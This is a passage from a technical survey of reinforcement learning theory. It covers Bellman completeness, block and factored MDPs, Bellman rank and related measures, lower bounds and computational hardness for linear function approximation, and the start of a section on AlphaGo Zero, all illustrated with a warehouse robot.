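For example, suppose there are three rooms with no rewards. Room A leads to C, B leads to A, and C leads back to itself. With only a constant feature, the class is complete, because any constant stays the same one step back. Adding a feature that equals 1 in room C and 0 elsewhere breaks completeness. One step back, this feature becomes a function that equals 1 in A and C and 0 in B, which no weighted sum of the two features can produce. A third feature for room A restores completeness, but using three features for three rooms is equivalent to storing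 a separate value for each room in a table.

So although a designer can make realisability a safer assumption by adding features, that alone doesn't make completeness safer. A warning sign of failure is that estimates grow as the learner works backwards, perhaps beyond the largest possible reward, which is 100 for the robot.

Linear systems with quadratic costs satisfy completeness if the features are the squares and products of the variables, so a designer might rely on completeness for a motor or a vehicle that stays close to its normal operating conditions. Every linear MDP is also complete, but Zanette and colleagues show that some complete worlds are not linear MDPs.

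Small violations do less damage than in the two-state example if the algorithm controls them. Zanette and colleagues define the inherent Bellman error as the largest distance between a function obtained by working back one step and the nearest function in the class. For ELEANOR, this error adds a loss per episode of order H√d times its size. For the robot with 50 features, the error would have to stay below about 0.014, on a scale where values go up to 100.

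*When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) measures violations of completeness differently, for learners that work from stored data. It uses a number, β, to describe how quickly completeness fails as a candidate function moves away from the true one. β is 0 for a complete class and 1 at worst.

### Exploring without leaving the class

Assuming only completeness causes a problem for exploration. The bonus in LSVI-UCB is the square root of a quadratic function of the features, so an estimate with the bonus added is no longer a weighted sum of features. This is harmless in a linear MDP, where backing up any function by one step gives a linear function. Completeness guarantees this only for functions that are already linear.

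ELEANOR avoids the problem by changing the weights themselves, so its estimates stay linear, but the joint optimisation is hard to compute. Golowich and Moitra instead designed bonuses that become linear when carried back one step. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of actions, but its running time and sample count grow as (HdA/ε) to a power proportional to A. If that power were exactly A, the robot, with its four actions, would need about 10¹³ episodes.

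Mhammedi and colleagues removed this dependence on the number of actions for deterministic transitions in 2026. The problem remains open for random transitions with many actions. Some earlier results also assume that the weights stay small, but Wu and colleagues show that this assumption can fail under completeness. Even in a table, one step back can multiply the length of the weight vector by √S.

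Completeness can also apply to classes without fixed features, such as neural networks. Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, prove a regret bound that depends on the eluder dimension and the logarithm of the effective number of candidates, but not on the number of states. They assume that working one step back from any value function, even one outside the class, gives a function in the class.

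They suggest that a sufficiently expressive neural network roughly meets this condition. A very large network probably does, but the guarantee also requires a small eluder dimension, and even a single ReLU can have an exponentially large one. A class large enough to be closed may therefore be too large for the bound to be useful.

### A few hidden states behind rich observations

A robot with a camera may never receive the same image twice, even if it only moves around a room of 10 by 10 squares. Shadows, dust and passing people change the image without changing where the robot can go. If the robot's square can always be identified from the image, and the square determines what happens next, the problem is a block MDP. Each hidden state, here a square, has its own block of possible observations, and no two blocks overlap.

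The learner doesn't know which images belong together. It has to find a good function from a class of candidates that take an image as input. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) shows that the number of episodes needed can be polynomial in the number of hidden states, the number of actions, the horizon and the logarithm of the number of candidates. It doesn't depend on the number of possible images. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) credits Krishnamurthy and colleagues with introducing this setting, which later became known as the block MDP.

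The logarithm grows slowly with the size of the class, so large classes are practical within limits. Going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles it. But a neural network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that is about 22 million.

In a room with 100 squares, this assumption replaces an enormous number of images with 100 hidden states. It is less useful in the warehouse, where the robot could use a camera instead of exact measurements, but there would still be 102.4 million hidden states.

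A low-rank MDP is more general, because one observation can correspond to a mixture of hidden factors. The state and action determine the probability of each of M hidden factors, and the factor that is drawn determines the distribution of the next state. The transition matrix has rank at most M, as in a linear MDP with M features, but the learner has to find the features itself.

Several algorithms for such worlds separate exploration from learning the task. As Mhammedi and colleagues describe, these algorithms first build a policy cover, a small set of policies that together reach every state about as often as any policy could, and then use data from those policies to learn values. They can ignore states that are very hard to reach. Under linear Bellman completeness, algorithms can't ignore such states, because removing them can make the class incomplete.

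The block assumption fails if an image leaves out something that affects what happens next. If the camera doesn't show the battery level, the same image and action will sometimes lead to a successful delivery and sometimes to a flat battery. If earlier images help to predict the outcome, the current image doesn't fully reveal the state. Using several images as one observation may solve the problem, as is commonly done in Atari games with the last four frames.

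### Worlds made of separate parts

In the warehouse, most variables have little effect on each other. The robot's next position depends on its current position and its action. The shelves and the battery don't affect it, as long as the battery isn't flat. A factored MDP uses this independence by describing each variable separately, with a list of the variables it depends on.

Suppose the battery level depends only on the previous level and the action, and each shelf depends only on whether it was full and where the robot is. The learner then has to learn what happens in the following situations:

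| Variable | Depends on | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Position and action | 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 |
| Battery | Level and action | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| 10 shelves | The shelf itself and the robot's position | 10 × 2 × 10,000 = 200,000 |

The total is 240,040, compared with 409.6 million state-action pairs in the full table. Replacing S × A with 240,040 in SAH³/ε² gives 2.4 billion episodes instead of 4 × 10¹², though this is a rough guide and not a theorem. An eleventh shelf adds 20,000 situations, whereas in the full table it doubles the number of states.

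With a second robot, the number of situations depends heavily on the list of dependencies. The second robot's position and battery add only 40,040 situations. But each shelf now depends on the positions of both robots, which makes 200 million situations per shelf and 2 billion in total. The designer can avoid this by telling the learner that a shelf depends only on whether some robot is next to it. Each shelf then has four situations, however many robots there are.

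The dependencies have to be correct, and the variables have to change independently of each other given the current state and action. Both conditions can fail in a real warehouse. If heavy loads drain the battery faster, its charge also depends on what the robot is carrying, and the errors in the battery predictions will vary with the load. If a delivery fills several shelves at once, the predictions for each shelf may be right on average, while the predicted combinations of full shelves almost never occur.

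Even a correct factored model doesn't give the learner a simple value function. The value of a position may depend on the battery and every shelf at once, so finding a good policy can still take a lot of computation.

### Bellman rank

The assumptions so far look quite different, but most of them limit the number of ways a candidate value function can be wrong. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* defines a single measure of this number, the Bellman rank.

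A candidate is inconsistent if the value it predicts for the current step differs from the reward plus the value it predicts for the next step. The average Bellman error is the average of this signed difference over the states that some policy reaches at a given step.

Suppose a learner can be in one of two states, X or Y, at the second step. It has four candidates. Candidate A has an error of 4 in X and 0 in Y, B has 0 and 2, C has 2 and −2, and the fourth candidate is Q*, which has no errors. Each candidate also recommends a policy, and these policies reach X with different probabilities. The average errors are:

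| Candidate tested | A's policy (always X) | B's policy (always Y) | C's policy (X 75%) | Q*'s policy (X 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Q* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every column is a mixture of the first two. The third, for example, is 75% of the first plus 25% of the second. The matrix therefore has rank 2, and its rank would be at most 2 even with a million candidates and a million columns. Once the learner knows every candidate's error under the first two policies, it can calculate the errors under all the other policies.

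An algorithm called OLIVE uses this to eliminate candidates. It follows the policy of the remaining candidate that predicts the highest total reward. If that candidate's predictions are consistent, the policy earns nearly as much as predicted, and the algorithm can stop because no other remaining candidate predicted more. Otherwise, it uses the new data to test all the candidates at once and removes those with large errors.

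Suppose A predicts the highest return. Its policy always reaches X, where A and C have errors, so the learner eliminates both. B remains because it is only wrong in Y. If B predicts a higher return than Q*, the learner follows B's policy next, reaches Y and eliminates B. That takes two rounds, the same as the rank. If the learner had only followed the policy of Q*, it would have kept C, because C's two errors cancel out under that policy.

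The Bellman rank is at most S in a table, at most M in a low-rank MDP, and at most the number of hidden states when a few of them produce rich observations. In a linear system with quadratic costs and n state variables, it is at most n² + 1, or 37 for six variables. The basic form of OLIVE needs a limited number of actions, so it doesn't apply directly to such a system, where actions are continuous. It also has to check every candidate one by one, which is infeasible for a neural network.

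### Extensions of Bellman rank

Rank counts how many columns are linearly independent. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) replaces rank with a count based on the eluder dimension. This count is the length of the longest sequence of arrival distributions in which each one can reveal an error that was nearly undetectable under the earlier ones. A problem has a low Bellman-eluder dimension if either its Bellman rank is low or its class has a low eluder dimension under the usual completeness conditions.

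Their algorithm, GOLF, keeps every candidate that fits the data from all earlier episodes well, and follows the most optimistic one. It generally needs fewer samples than OLIVE, but it requires completeness because a large squared error can come from either a bad candidate or chance. With a complete class, the learner can compare the candidate's error with that of the best fit in the class. Both errors are affected by the same random outcomes, so the noise largely cancels out. OLIVE doesn't need completeness because it uses plain averages, in which chance errors cancel.

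*Bilinear Classes* (2021) extends Bellman rank in a different way. It still treats an error as a product of one vector for the candidate and another for the policy, but allows other measures of error. It therefore also covers learners that predict transitions rather than values, for example in factored MDPs. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi find that neither their own framework nor bilinear classes contains the other. Their framework doesn't cover some models of transitions, and bilinear classes leave out some problems with a low eluder dimension.

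*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces coverability, a property of the world rather than of the candidates. It is based on a measure of how well stored data cover the behaviour to be learned. A world has a coverability of C if a single distribution gives every state-action pair at least 1/C of the probability that any policy can give it.

A hall has 1,000 doors, each leading to a different room. If the learner chooses the door, then for each room, some policy reaches it with certainty. A single distribution has to share its probability among the 1,000 rooms, so C is 1,000, counting only the rooms. If chance picks the door, every policy reaches each room with probability 1 in 1,000, and C is 1. Both cases have the same number of states, but the learner doesn't have to search when chance picks the door.

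The learner still has to learn what to do in the rooms. Low coverability and completeness are enough for GOLF to learn efficiently, but the number of episodes it needs also depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions. If the learner treats the rooms as unrelated, this logarithm grows in proportion to the number of rooms. So although low coverability reduces the exploration needed, the learner still needs some form of generalisation to avoid learning every room separately.

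### A measure with a lower bound

Each of these measures can show that a problem is learnable, but a high value of the measure doesn't show that the problem is hard. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, propose the decision-estimation coefficient, which can show either.

It is the value of a game between the learner and an adversary. The learner has a best guess about how the world works and chooses a mixture of policies. The adversary then chooses the true world from the class of possible models. The adversary's score is

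(regret of the learner's policies) − γ × (how clearly the data would show that the guess is wrong)

where γ sets the price of being noticed. The difference between the guess and the true world is measured with the squared Hellinger distance, a standard distance between probability distributions. The coefficient is the score when both sides play as well as possible, for the guess that makes the game hardest.

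If the coefficient is low, the learner can always choose policies that either perform well or quickly reveal that its guess is wrong. If it is high, then whatever the learner does, there is a world in which it loses a lot and learns little from its losses.

For a bandit with A arms, the coefficient is about A/γ. Over T rounds, the regret is at least about the smaller of γ and T × A/γ, with γ chosen to make that smaller value as large as possible. This happens when the two are equal, at γ = √(AT), which gives the known rate of √(AT).

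The upper bound has an extra factor because the learner makes errors while improving its guess from data, and these errors add to the regret. For a finite set of models, this factor is roughly the logarithm of the number of models. The lower bound doesn't include it, so the two bounds can be far apart when the set is large.

For linear MDPs, for example, Foster and colleagues report a lower bound of √(dT) from the coefficient, but the best possible regret is of order d√T, ignoring the horizon in both cases. With 50 features (d = 50), the lower bound therefore implies 50 times too few episodes. For a table, the lower bound matches the best possible regret apart from logarithms and the horizon.

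If Q* is linear and nothing else is known, the coefficient also gives a lower bound that grows in proportion to the number of features, d, when transitions are deterministic, and as 2^d when they are random. For 50 features, 2^d is about 10¹⁵.

### Counting the agent's states instead of the world's

Each assumption so far is about the world, and a designer may not be able to justify any of them for a warehouse full of people, vehicles and changing deliveries. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021), Dong, Van Roy and Zhou instead consider an agent that keeps only a limited summary of its history, called the agent state, and updates it after every action and observation. The world can be arbitrarily complex.

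The agent uses an optimistic form of Q-learning with one table entry for each pair of agent state and action. The time it needs to approach its long-run performance is polynomial in the number of agent states and in the time required to evaluate the best policy it can represent. This time doesn't depend on the number of states in the world.

For example, the warehouse robot could track only its position and whether the nearest shelf is full. It would then have 20,000 agent states instead of 102.4 million states, and adding an eleventh shelf would not increase the number of agent states.

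In return, the agent gives up the guarantee of coming within any chosen ε of the optimum. The bound on its long-run loss is proportional to the distortion, which measures how much optimal values differ between situations that the agent treats as the same. A robot that ignores its battery would sometimes stop far from a charger, however long it trained, so its learning curve would level off below the optimum. Unlike the flat curve of a robot that explores badly, this one would rise again only after the designer added the battery level to the agent state.

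## How good features can still fail, in samples or in computation

Suppose a designer has found 50 features that, with the right weights, add up to the exact value of every action in every state. The learner only has to find 50 weights for each step. In supervised learning, a few hundred examples would usually be enough. A reinforcement learner can also learn from limited experience if nothing is random, because the algorithm optimistic constraint propagation has at most one suboptimal episode per unknown weight. But if outcomes are random or the features are slightly wrong, the same features may be almost useless.

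Most results on this question only distinguish polynomial from exponential growth. A polynomial number of samples grows as a fixed power of the number of features d, the horizon H and 1/ε. An exponential number can double with every extra feature, as 2^d does.

### Features that are nearly right

Du and colleagues used a binary tree much like the one in the proof by Kearns and colleagues. A single leaf gives a reward of 1, and the learner knows everything about the tree except which leaf that is. A tree with 30 levels has 537 million leaves, and the learner has to check about half of them on average to find the reward.

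Suppose the designer gives each node a random vector of d features, scaled to length 1. When d is large, two random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles, so their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is close to 0. If the weights at some level equal the vector of the node on the rewarded route, the weighted sum is 1 for that node and close to 0 for all the others. These sums match the true values to within a small error δ.

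The features can therefore represent the values almost exactly, wherever the reward is placed. But the designer chose them without knowing where the reward is, so they don't help the learner find it.

Du and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least about

min(S, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16))

episodes to find a policy within 1/2 of the optimum. Two actions are enough for this, and the features may even approximate the values of every policy as well as those of the best one. The number becomes exponential in H once δ is of the order of √(H/d).

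With an error of 0.1, the last term is about 4 × 10¹³ for 50,000 features but less than 2 for 1,000, so the theorem gives no useful limit for small feature sets. The theorem matters more for neural networks, whose last layer often supplies the features and can be very wide.

The number of states appears in the formula because a learner can always ignore the features and treat every state separately. For a world the size of the warehouse, the bound is at most 102.4 million episodes.

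A learner that assumes nearly linear transitions also fails on the same tree if the assumption only limits the error in each transition probability. The guarantee for nearly linear MDPs in the last section avoids this problem because it assumes a limit on the error in the probability of every set of next states.

Knowing that the best policy is simple helps even less. In the tree, one feature that is +1 for left and −1 for right can express the best policy exactly, with a weight of +1 or −1 at each level. With 30 levels, the learner has only 29 signs to find, but it gets no reward until all 29 are right. Du and colleagues prove that learning can take about min(2^H, 2^d) episodes even when the features separate the best action from the others by a clear margin. A learner that can watch an expert avoids this problem, because a single demonstration reveals all 29 signs.

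### Why supervised learning doesn't have this problem

A program that always predicts 0 would do very well on random leaves, but the reinforcement learner is looking for the one exception, as in the search for a parcel on 100 shelves.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) quantify the comparison in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*. If d features fit the truth to within ε everywhere, a supervised learner with n examples has an average squared error of about d/n + ε². With enough examples, its typical error is about as small as the features allow, however large d is.

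This works because the test cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, but a reinforcement learner chooses its own cases. It takes the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to go where its estimates are too high, and its largest error can matter more than its average one. Du and colleagues explain the difficulty in terms of the data distribution. The learner would do well if it could fit its weights on the states that a good policy visits, but it can't identify those states until it has a good policy.

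A learner limited to stored data can fail for a related reason. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with $Q^*$-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) constructs worlds with only four candidate value functions. The four candidates form a Bellman complete class that contains the true function, and the data cover everything the best policy does.

The learner first chooses between two actions, each leading to a different large group of states. After one group, it can tell from the data how to earn the full reward. After the other, it would have to guess between two actions that never appear in the data. It needs to know which first action leads to the safe group, but the data consist of single steps, so it can connect a first action with its later consequences only if the same intermediate state appears in two records. This takes about √S records, or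 10,000 for a world the size of the warehouse. The immediate rewards also differ by a small amount Δ, so the learner could instead find the answer from about 1/Δ² records. A learner that could act for itself would try each action and see where it led.

### How much accuracy is still cheap

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, reduce the tree to a simpler problem in which one action out of many gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. Whether features with error ε can help to find that action depends on ε√d.

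If ε√d is large, where d is the number of features and ε is their approximation error, the features may contain no information about the problem. For a million actions, about 11,000 random features are enough to fit the rewards to within 0.1, whichever action is best. A designer who reports those figures may therefore have learned nothing about which action that is.

If ε√d is small, the features must be informative, because so few random features could not fit that closely. With 50 features and an error of 0.001, Van Roy and Dong's formulas guarantee finding an action within 0.08 of the best after at most 1,485 trials, however many actions there are.

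Lattimore and colleagues need even fewer trials because they choose in advance a small set of actions whose features together determine the weights well. With d features and no noise, about 4d log log d + 16 trials are enough to find an action within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. For 50 features, that is 289 trials and a loss of at most 22ε.

Demanding more accuracy can greatly increase the number of trials a learner needs. With d = 1,000 features whose own error is ε, about 7,700 trials are enough to find an action within 91ε of the best, but guaranteeing a loss below 2ε may take about 2 × 10¹³ trials. Someone with many features should therefore expect to lose on the order of √d times the features' error, and should check whether that is acceptable before seeking more accuracy.

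### Exact features with random rewards

The argument so far depends on slightly wrong features. Du and colleagues left open whether exact features would be enough. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proved that exact features are not enough. Even with a simulator, the number of calls the learner needs in the worst case is exponential in d or in H, whichever is smaller.

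In this example, the same action is right in every state. Taking it earns a fixed reward immediately, and the rest of the episode gives no more. Every other action leads deeper into a tree and earns nothing until the last step, where the reward is 1 with a tiny probability and otherwise 0. That probability depends slightly on which action is right, and the final reward is the learner's only clue until it tries the right action.

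The difference in value between right and wrong actions is tiny at the last step and grows by a factor of at least 1.5 with each step back. Over 100 steps, it can grow from about 10⁻¹⁸ to 1/4. The first decision is therefore important, but the evidence about it is almost undetectable.

Transitions in this world are deterministic, and only the rewards at the last step are random. If those rewards were fixed at their averages, a learner could observe a reward of 10⁻¹⁸ once and treat it as an equation, as optimistic constraint propagation does. When the reward is instead 1 with probability 10⁻¹⁸, the learner needs about 10¹⁸ tries to see it even once.

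For 5,000 features and 100 steps, the proof gives a minimum of about 6 × 10¹⁵ simulator calls on average. With these numbers, the world in the proof has about 9 × 10¹⁶ actions, which makes it very different from the problem faced by a robot with only four actions.

Short episodes are easier. Weisz and colleagues also show that, with d features and H steps per episode, least-squares value iteration needs at most about H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² calls to come within δ of the optimum, ignoring logarithms. With 50 features, the bound is about 4 million/δ² for two steps and 5 × 10²³/δ² for ten. It grows this quickly because the error in the estimates can grow by a factor of about √d with each step back from the end of the episode.

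### When the best action is clearly best

The world of Weisz and colleagues relies on tiny differences in value. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, show that a learner without a simulator can need exponentially many episodes even when the best action is better than the others by a fixed amount in every state.

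The construction starts with m vectors of length 1 that are nearly at right angles, meaning that the inner product of any two is between −1/6 and 1/6. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that at least exp(d/288) such vectors exist in d dimensions. This lower bound is about 32 vectors for d = 1,000 and 35 million for d = 5,000.

Each vector belongs to one state and one action, so there are m states and m actions, plus an end state where the learner can earn nothing more. One action, a*, is right in every state. Suppose the learner is in state i, which isn't the state that belongs to a*. For any other action j, let p be the inner product of vᵢ and vⱼ plus 1/3, so that p is between 1/6 and 1/2. Before the last step, the learner's choices are:

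| Action | Reward | What follows | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right action a* | Inner product of vᵢ and v* plus 1/3 | The end state | At least 1/6 |
| The state's own action i | 1/8 | The end state | 1/8 |
| Any other action j | −p/3 | State j with probability p, otherwise the end state | At most 1/12 |

The right action is better than every other by at least 1/24. This also holds in the state that belongs to a*, where the right action earns 1/8 and the others are worth at most 1/12.

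The values are also exactly linear. If the learner takes a wrong action j and survives, it can take a* next and earn the inner product of vⱼ and v* plus 1/3. The total value of action j is therefore

−p/3 + p × (inner product of vⱼ and v* + 1/3) = p × (inner product of vⱼ and v*).

The penalty cancels the 1/3, leaving a weighted sum of the features p × vⱼ. The learner knows these features but not their weights, which are the entries of v*. One extra feature accounts for the state's own action and the end state.

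A learner has only two ways to find out anything about v*. One is to take a*. Before the last step, the rewards and transitions of a wrong action don't depend on which action is right, so trying it rules out only that action. An episode allows at most two tries on average before it reaches the end state, so with 35 million actions the learner needs about 9 million episodes for an even chance of having tried a*. A learner that ignored the features and tried each action in turn would do just as well.

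The other way is to reach the last step, where the rewards do depend on v*. But each wrong action ends the episode with probability at least 1/2. With 20 steps, at most one episode in about 500,000 reaches the last step without taking a*, and with 100 steps, at most one in 6 × 10²⁹.

A simulator removes the difficulty because it can start the learner at the last step. The rewards there are exact weighted sums of the features, so when d = 5,000, the learner can find all the weights with at most 5,001 well-chosen queries. In the tabular case, however, a simulator hardly changes the known bounds.

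The problem remains even when Wang and colleagues modify the world so that some policy can reach every state with certainty. The route to those states begins with a*, so only a learner that has already found the right action can use it.

### Conditions that help

Du and colleagues showed that a simulator and a clear best action are enough in general. The learner starts at the last step and estimates the values until its errors are smaller than half the gap between the best action and the second best, so it knows the best action in every state there. One step earlier, it can follow these actions and observe the rewards, so errors don't build up from step to step.

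Wang and colleagues prove that, without a simulator, the number of episodes needed is polynomial if the best action is clearly better than the others and a low-variance condition holds. The condition requires that, for every policy and at every step, the average squared shortfall from the optimum is at most a constant C times the square of the average shortfall. The loss therefore must not be concentrated in a few rare states.

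The world with the end state violates this condition badly. Suppose a fraction q of the runs survives with some shortfall, while the others have ended and have none. The ratio C is then 1/q, which is at least 6 × 10²⁹ after 99 wrong actions. Wang and colleagues also prove a version for features that are spread out without rare extreme values, as in a normal distribution. Neither result depends on the number of actions, but both conditions must hold for every policy, which is hard to check in advance.

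Features that fit the values of every policy also avoid this problem. A simulator is then enough, even if the best action isn't clearly better than the others. Lattimore and colleagues alternate between estimating a policy's values and improving the policy. Their method needs a polynomial number of samples, which doesn't depend on the number of states.

However, for 50 features, a discount factor of 0.99 and a permitted loss of 10, the formula gives about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ samples, leaving out constants. The warehouse table needs an estimated 4 × 10¹² episodes, which is only 4 × 10¹⁴ steps. The features would need fewer samples than the table only if the warehouse had about ten more shelves. They would also have to fit the values of every policy to within about 0.0001.

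### Worlds with few actions

The two constructions with exact features need exponentially many actions, so they don't settle how hard the problem is for a robot with only four. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) shows that the number of simulator calls can be exponential with far fewer actions, as soon as there are d^(1/4) or √H of them, whichever is smaller. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, that is ten actions. The bound grows more slowly than the earlier ones, roughly as 2 to the power of that smaller value, which gives about 1,000 calls in this example if we ignore the unknown constants.

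Splitting each choice into yes-or-no decisions leaves only two actions per state, and ten such decisions can select one action out of 1,024. However, the half-finished choices are new states that need features of their own. The lower bound rules out a general method for making a small set of such features from the old ones.

The TensorPlan algorithm was designed for worlds where the value of each state under the best policy, V*, is a weighted sum of features. It uses a simulator to choose an action for the current state, and the number of simulator calls is polynomial in (dH/δ)^A, where δ is the permitted loss. When the number of actions, A, is fixed, this is polynomial in dH/δ.

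The exponent A comes from the Bellman equation. In every state, at least one action must satisfy the equation exactly, although the planner doesn't know which, so the product of all the actions' errors must be zero. Each error is linear in the d unknown weights, so multiplying the A errors together gives an equation that is linear in about d^A products of weights. With 50 features and four actions, that is about 6 million products. The planner can eliminate wrong candidate weights just as it would with 6 million ordinary features.

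If the number of calls were exactly (dH/δ)^A and δ were 10, the robot would need about 6 × 10¹⁰ calls for each decision. With ten actions, it would need about 10²⁷.

Weisz, Szepesvári and György extended the guarantee to worlds where Q* is linear and transitions are deterministic, even if rewards are random. They left open the case with few actions, a linear Q* and random transitions, which would suit many real robots.

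The features may also have to be right in states that never occur. *Bilinear Classes* showed that if V* and Q* are both linear in every state, a polynomial number of samples is enough for any number of actions. But if they are linear only in the states the learner can reach, the exponential lower bound applies. The learner doesn't know which states are unreachable, so it can't simply delete them. The positions a robot arm can reach without hitting something, for example, may form a very complicated shape, and features that are right everywhere would have to encode it.

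### When there is enough data but not enough computing time

TensorPlan needs few simulator calls, but its computing time can be exponential, and a polynomial-time method almost certainly doesn't exist. Kane, Lovett and colleagues proved in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that no algorithm finds a good policy in polynomial time unless NP = RP, even if V* and Q* are both exactly linear in the features, transitions are deterministic and there are only two actions. NP = RP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which few computer scientists believe.

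The proof turns a logic puzzle called Unique-3-SAT into a world. The puzzle has v variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". The solver has to satisfy every clause, and there is at most one solution. No fast algorithm exists for this problem unless NP = RP.

In the corresponding world, a state is an assignment of true or false to all the variables. The learner has three actions, each of which flips a different variable in a three-variable clause that the current assignment violates. The solution satisfies this clause, so it differs from the current assignment in at least one of the three variables, and flipping that variable brings the learner closer to the solution. The learner receives a large reward if it reaches the solution. If time runs out first, it has such a small chance of a reward that a fast algorithm will almost never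 receive one.

The value of a state depends on its distance from the solution and the time left. The distance is a weighted sum of the variables, so Kane and colleagues can write the values as weighted sums of a manageable number of features, each a product of variables. An algorithm that learned quickly in this world would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

The learner still needs little data. With unlimited computing time, it can find an assignment that satisfies every clause it has seen so far and test it in the simulator. Either the assignment is the solution, or the simulator returns a new clause that the assignment violates. The number of clauses is proportional to v, so the learner finishes after a number of tests at most proportional to v. But to find each assignment to test, it has to solve a puzzle of the same kind.

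Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) strengthened the result in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They rely on the common assumption, known as the Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, that even randomised algorithms need exponential time to solve such puzzles. Under this assumption, the learning problem takes computing time exponential in the number of features and the horizon.

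Having features that also fit some other policies doesn't help much. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (Karimi, 2025) considers features that fit every policy in a limited set. Learning is NP-hard if the set contains policies that always take the action with the highest score. If the policies choose at random but favour higher scores, computing time grows exponentially with the number of features, under the same hypothesis. These are worst-case results, and a particular problem may be much easier, as many large logic puzzles from industry are.

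### Where fast algorithms exist

Bellman completeness is a stronger assumption, and nobody has proved that fast learning is impossible under it. Algorithms such as OLIVE, GOLF and ELEANOR need only a polynomial number of samples, but they have to solve optimisation problems for which no fast method is known.

Golowich and Moitra's algorithm is fast only when there are few actions. With two actions instead of four, the earlier estimate of 10¹³ episodes for the robot would fall to about a million, and with ten it would rise to 10³⁷. Golowich and Moitra know of no other reinforcement learning problem where a natural algorithm works for two actions but can't be extended to many, although a polynomial dependence on the number of actions is possible. They leave open whether a better algorithm exists or this growth in episodes is unavoidable.

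Two papers from March 2026 make progress on problems with deterministic transitions but random rewards and starting states. In one, Mhammedi and colleagues study linear Bellman completeness with any number of actions. Their algorithm can explore with at most d policies per step, because the average features of these policies can be combined, with limited weights, into those of any other policy.

*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) assumes instead that the features fit the values of every policy. Unlike Bellman completeness, this assumption cannot become false when the designer adds features.

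Earlier fast algorithms for this setting needed a simulator because their data went out of date. Suppose a robot turns left and then earns 40 by following its current policy. If it later changes the policy, 40 may no longer be the right value for turning left. The robot may never see that state again on its own, but a simulator lets it return there and measure again.

Frozen Policy Iteration avoids the problem by keeping only data that will stay valid:

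1. In each state, the learner checks whether its data already determine the value of every action well enough. If they do, it takes the best action and never changes this choice. If not, it tries an action whose value is still uncertain.
2. After the episode, it finds the last step at which it took an uncertain action.
3. It stores that state and action together with the total reward from there to the end, and discards the rest of the episode.

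After the stored action, the learner passed only through states where its choice was already frozen. Transitions are also deterministic, so repeating the action in the same state always leads along the same route, and the stored total remains a fair sample of the action's value under all later policies.

The regret over T episodes is at most of order √(d²H⁶T), ignoring logarithms. With 50 features, H = 100 and ε = 10, this gives about 2.5 × 10¹³ episodes, six times the estimate for the warehouse table. But this estimate doesn't depend on the number of states, so with three more shelves the table would need more episodes.

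But the warehouse can't meet the condition with 50 features. If two policies differ only in what they do in one state at one step, and the difference affects the reward, then their values one step earlier differ only for the actions that lead to that state. The features have to express this difference, and the matching difference for every other state where the choice matters. In a deterministic world, there must therefore be at least as many features as there are such states that the learner can move into at any one step, and in the warehouse that is nearly all of them.

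The deterministic setting is less restrictive than it may seem. Ke and colleagues point out that in many standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the starting position is the main source of randomness. The same is true of Atari games unless the designers add random delays to the player's actions.

The table shows the worst case for a learner under each condition. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless NP = RP.

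| Condition | Samples | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Q* linear, no random rewards or transitions | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Q* linear up to an error of order √(H/d) | Exponential, even with known transitions | Exponential |
| Q* linear, random rewards, many actions | Exponential, even with a simulator | Exponential |
| Q* linear, clear best action, many actions, no simulator | Exponential | Exponential |
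| Q* linear, deterministic transitions, random rewards, few actions | Polynomial with a simulator | Hard |
| Q* linear, random transitions, few actions | Left open in 2021 | Hard |
| V* and Q* linear in every state | Polynomial | Hard |
| Linear Bellman completeness, random transitions | Polynomial | Polynomial for few actions, open for many |
| Linear Bellman completeness, deterministic transitions | Polynomial | Polynomial |
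| Features fit every policy, with a simulator | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Features fit every policy, random transitions, no simulator | Polynomial | No fast algorithm known |
| Features fit every policy, deterministic transitions, no simulator | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Linear MDP | Polynomial | Polynomial |

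## Checking the theory against agents that learned games from scratch

The game of Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many for any learner to try one by one. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. At about 200 moves per game, it learned from roughly a billion positions, or one in every 2 × 10¹⁶¹. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

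This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because AlphaGo Zero learned without human data but was not a tabula rasa learner. It had several advantages:

- It knew the rules, including how to tell who had won.
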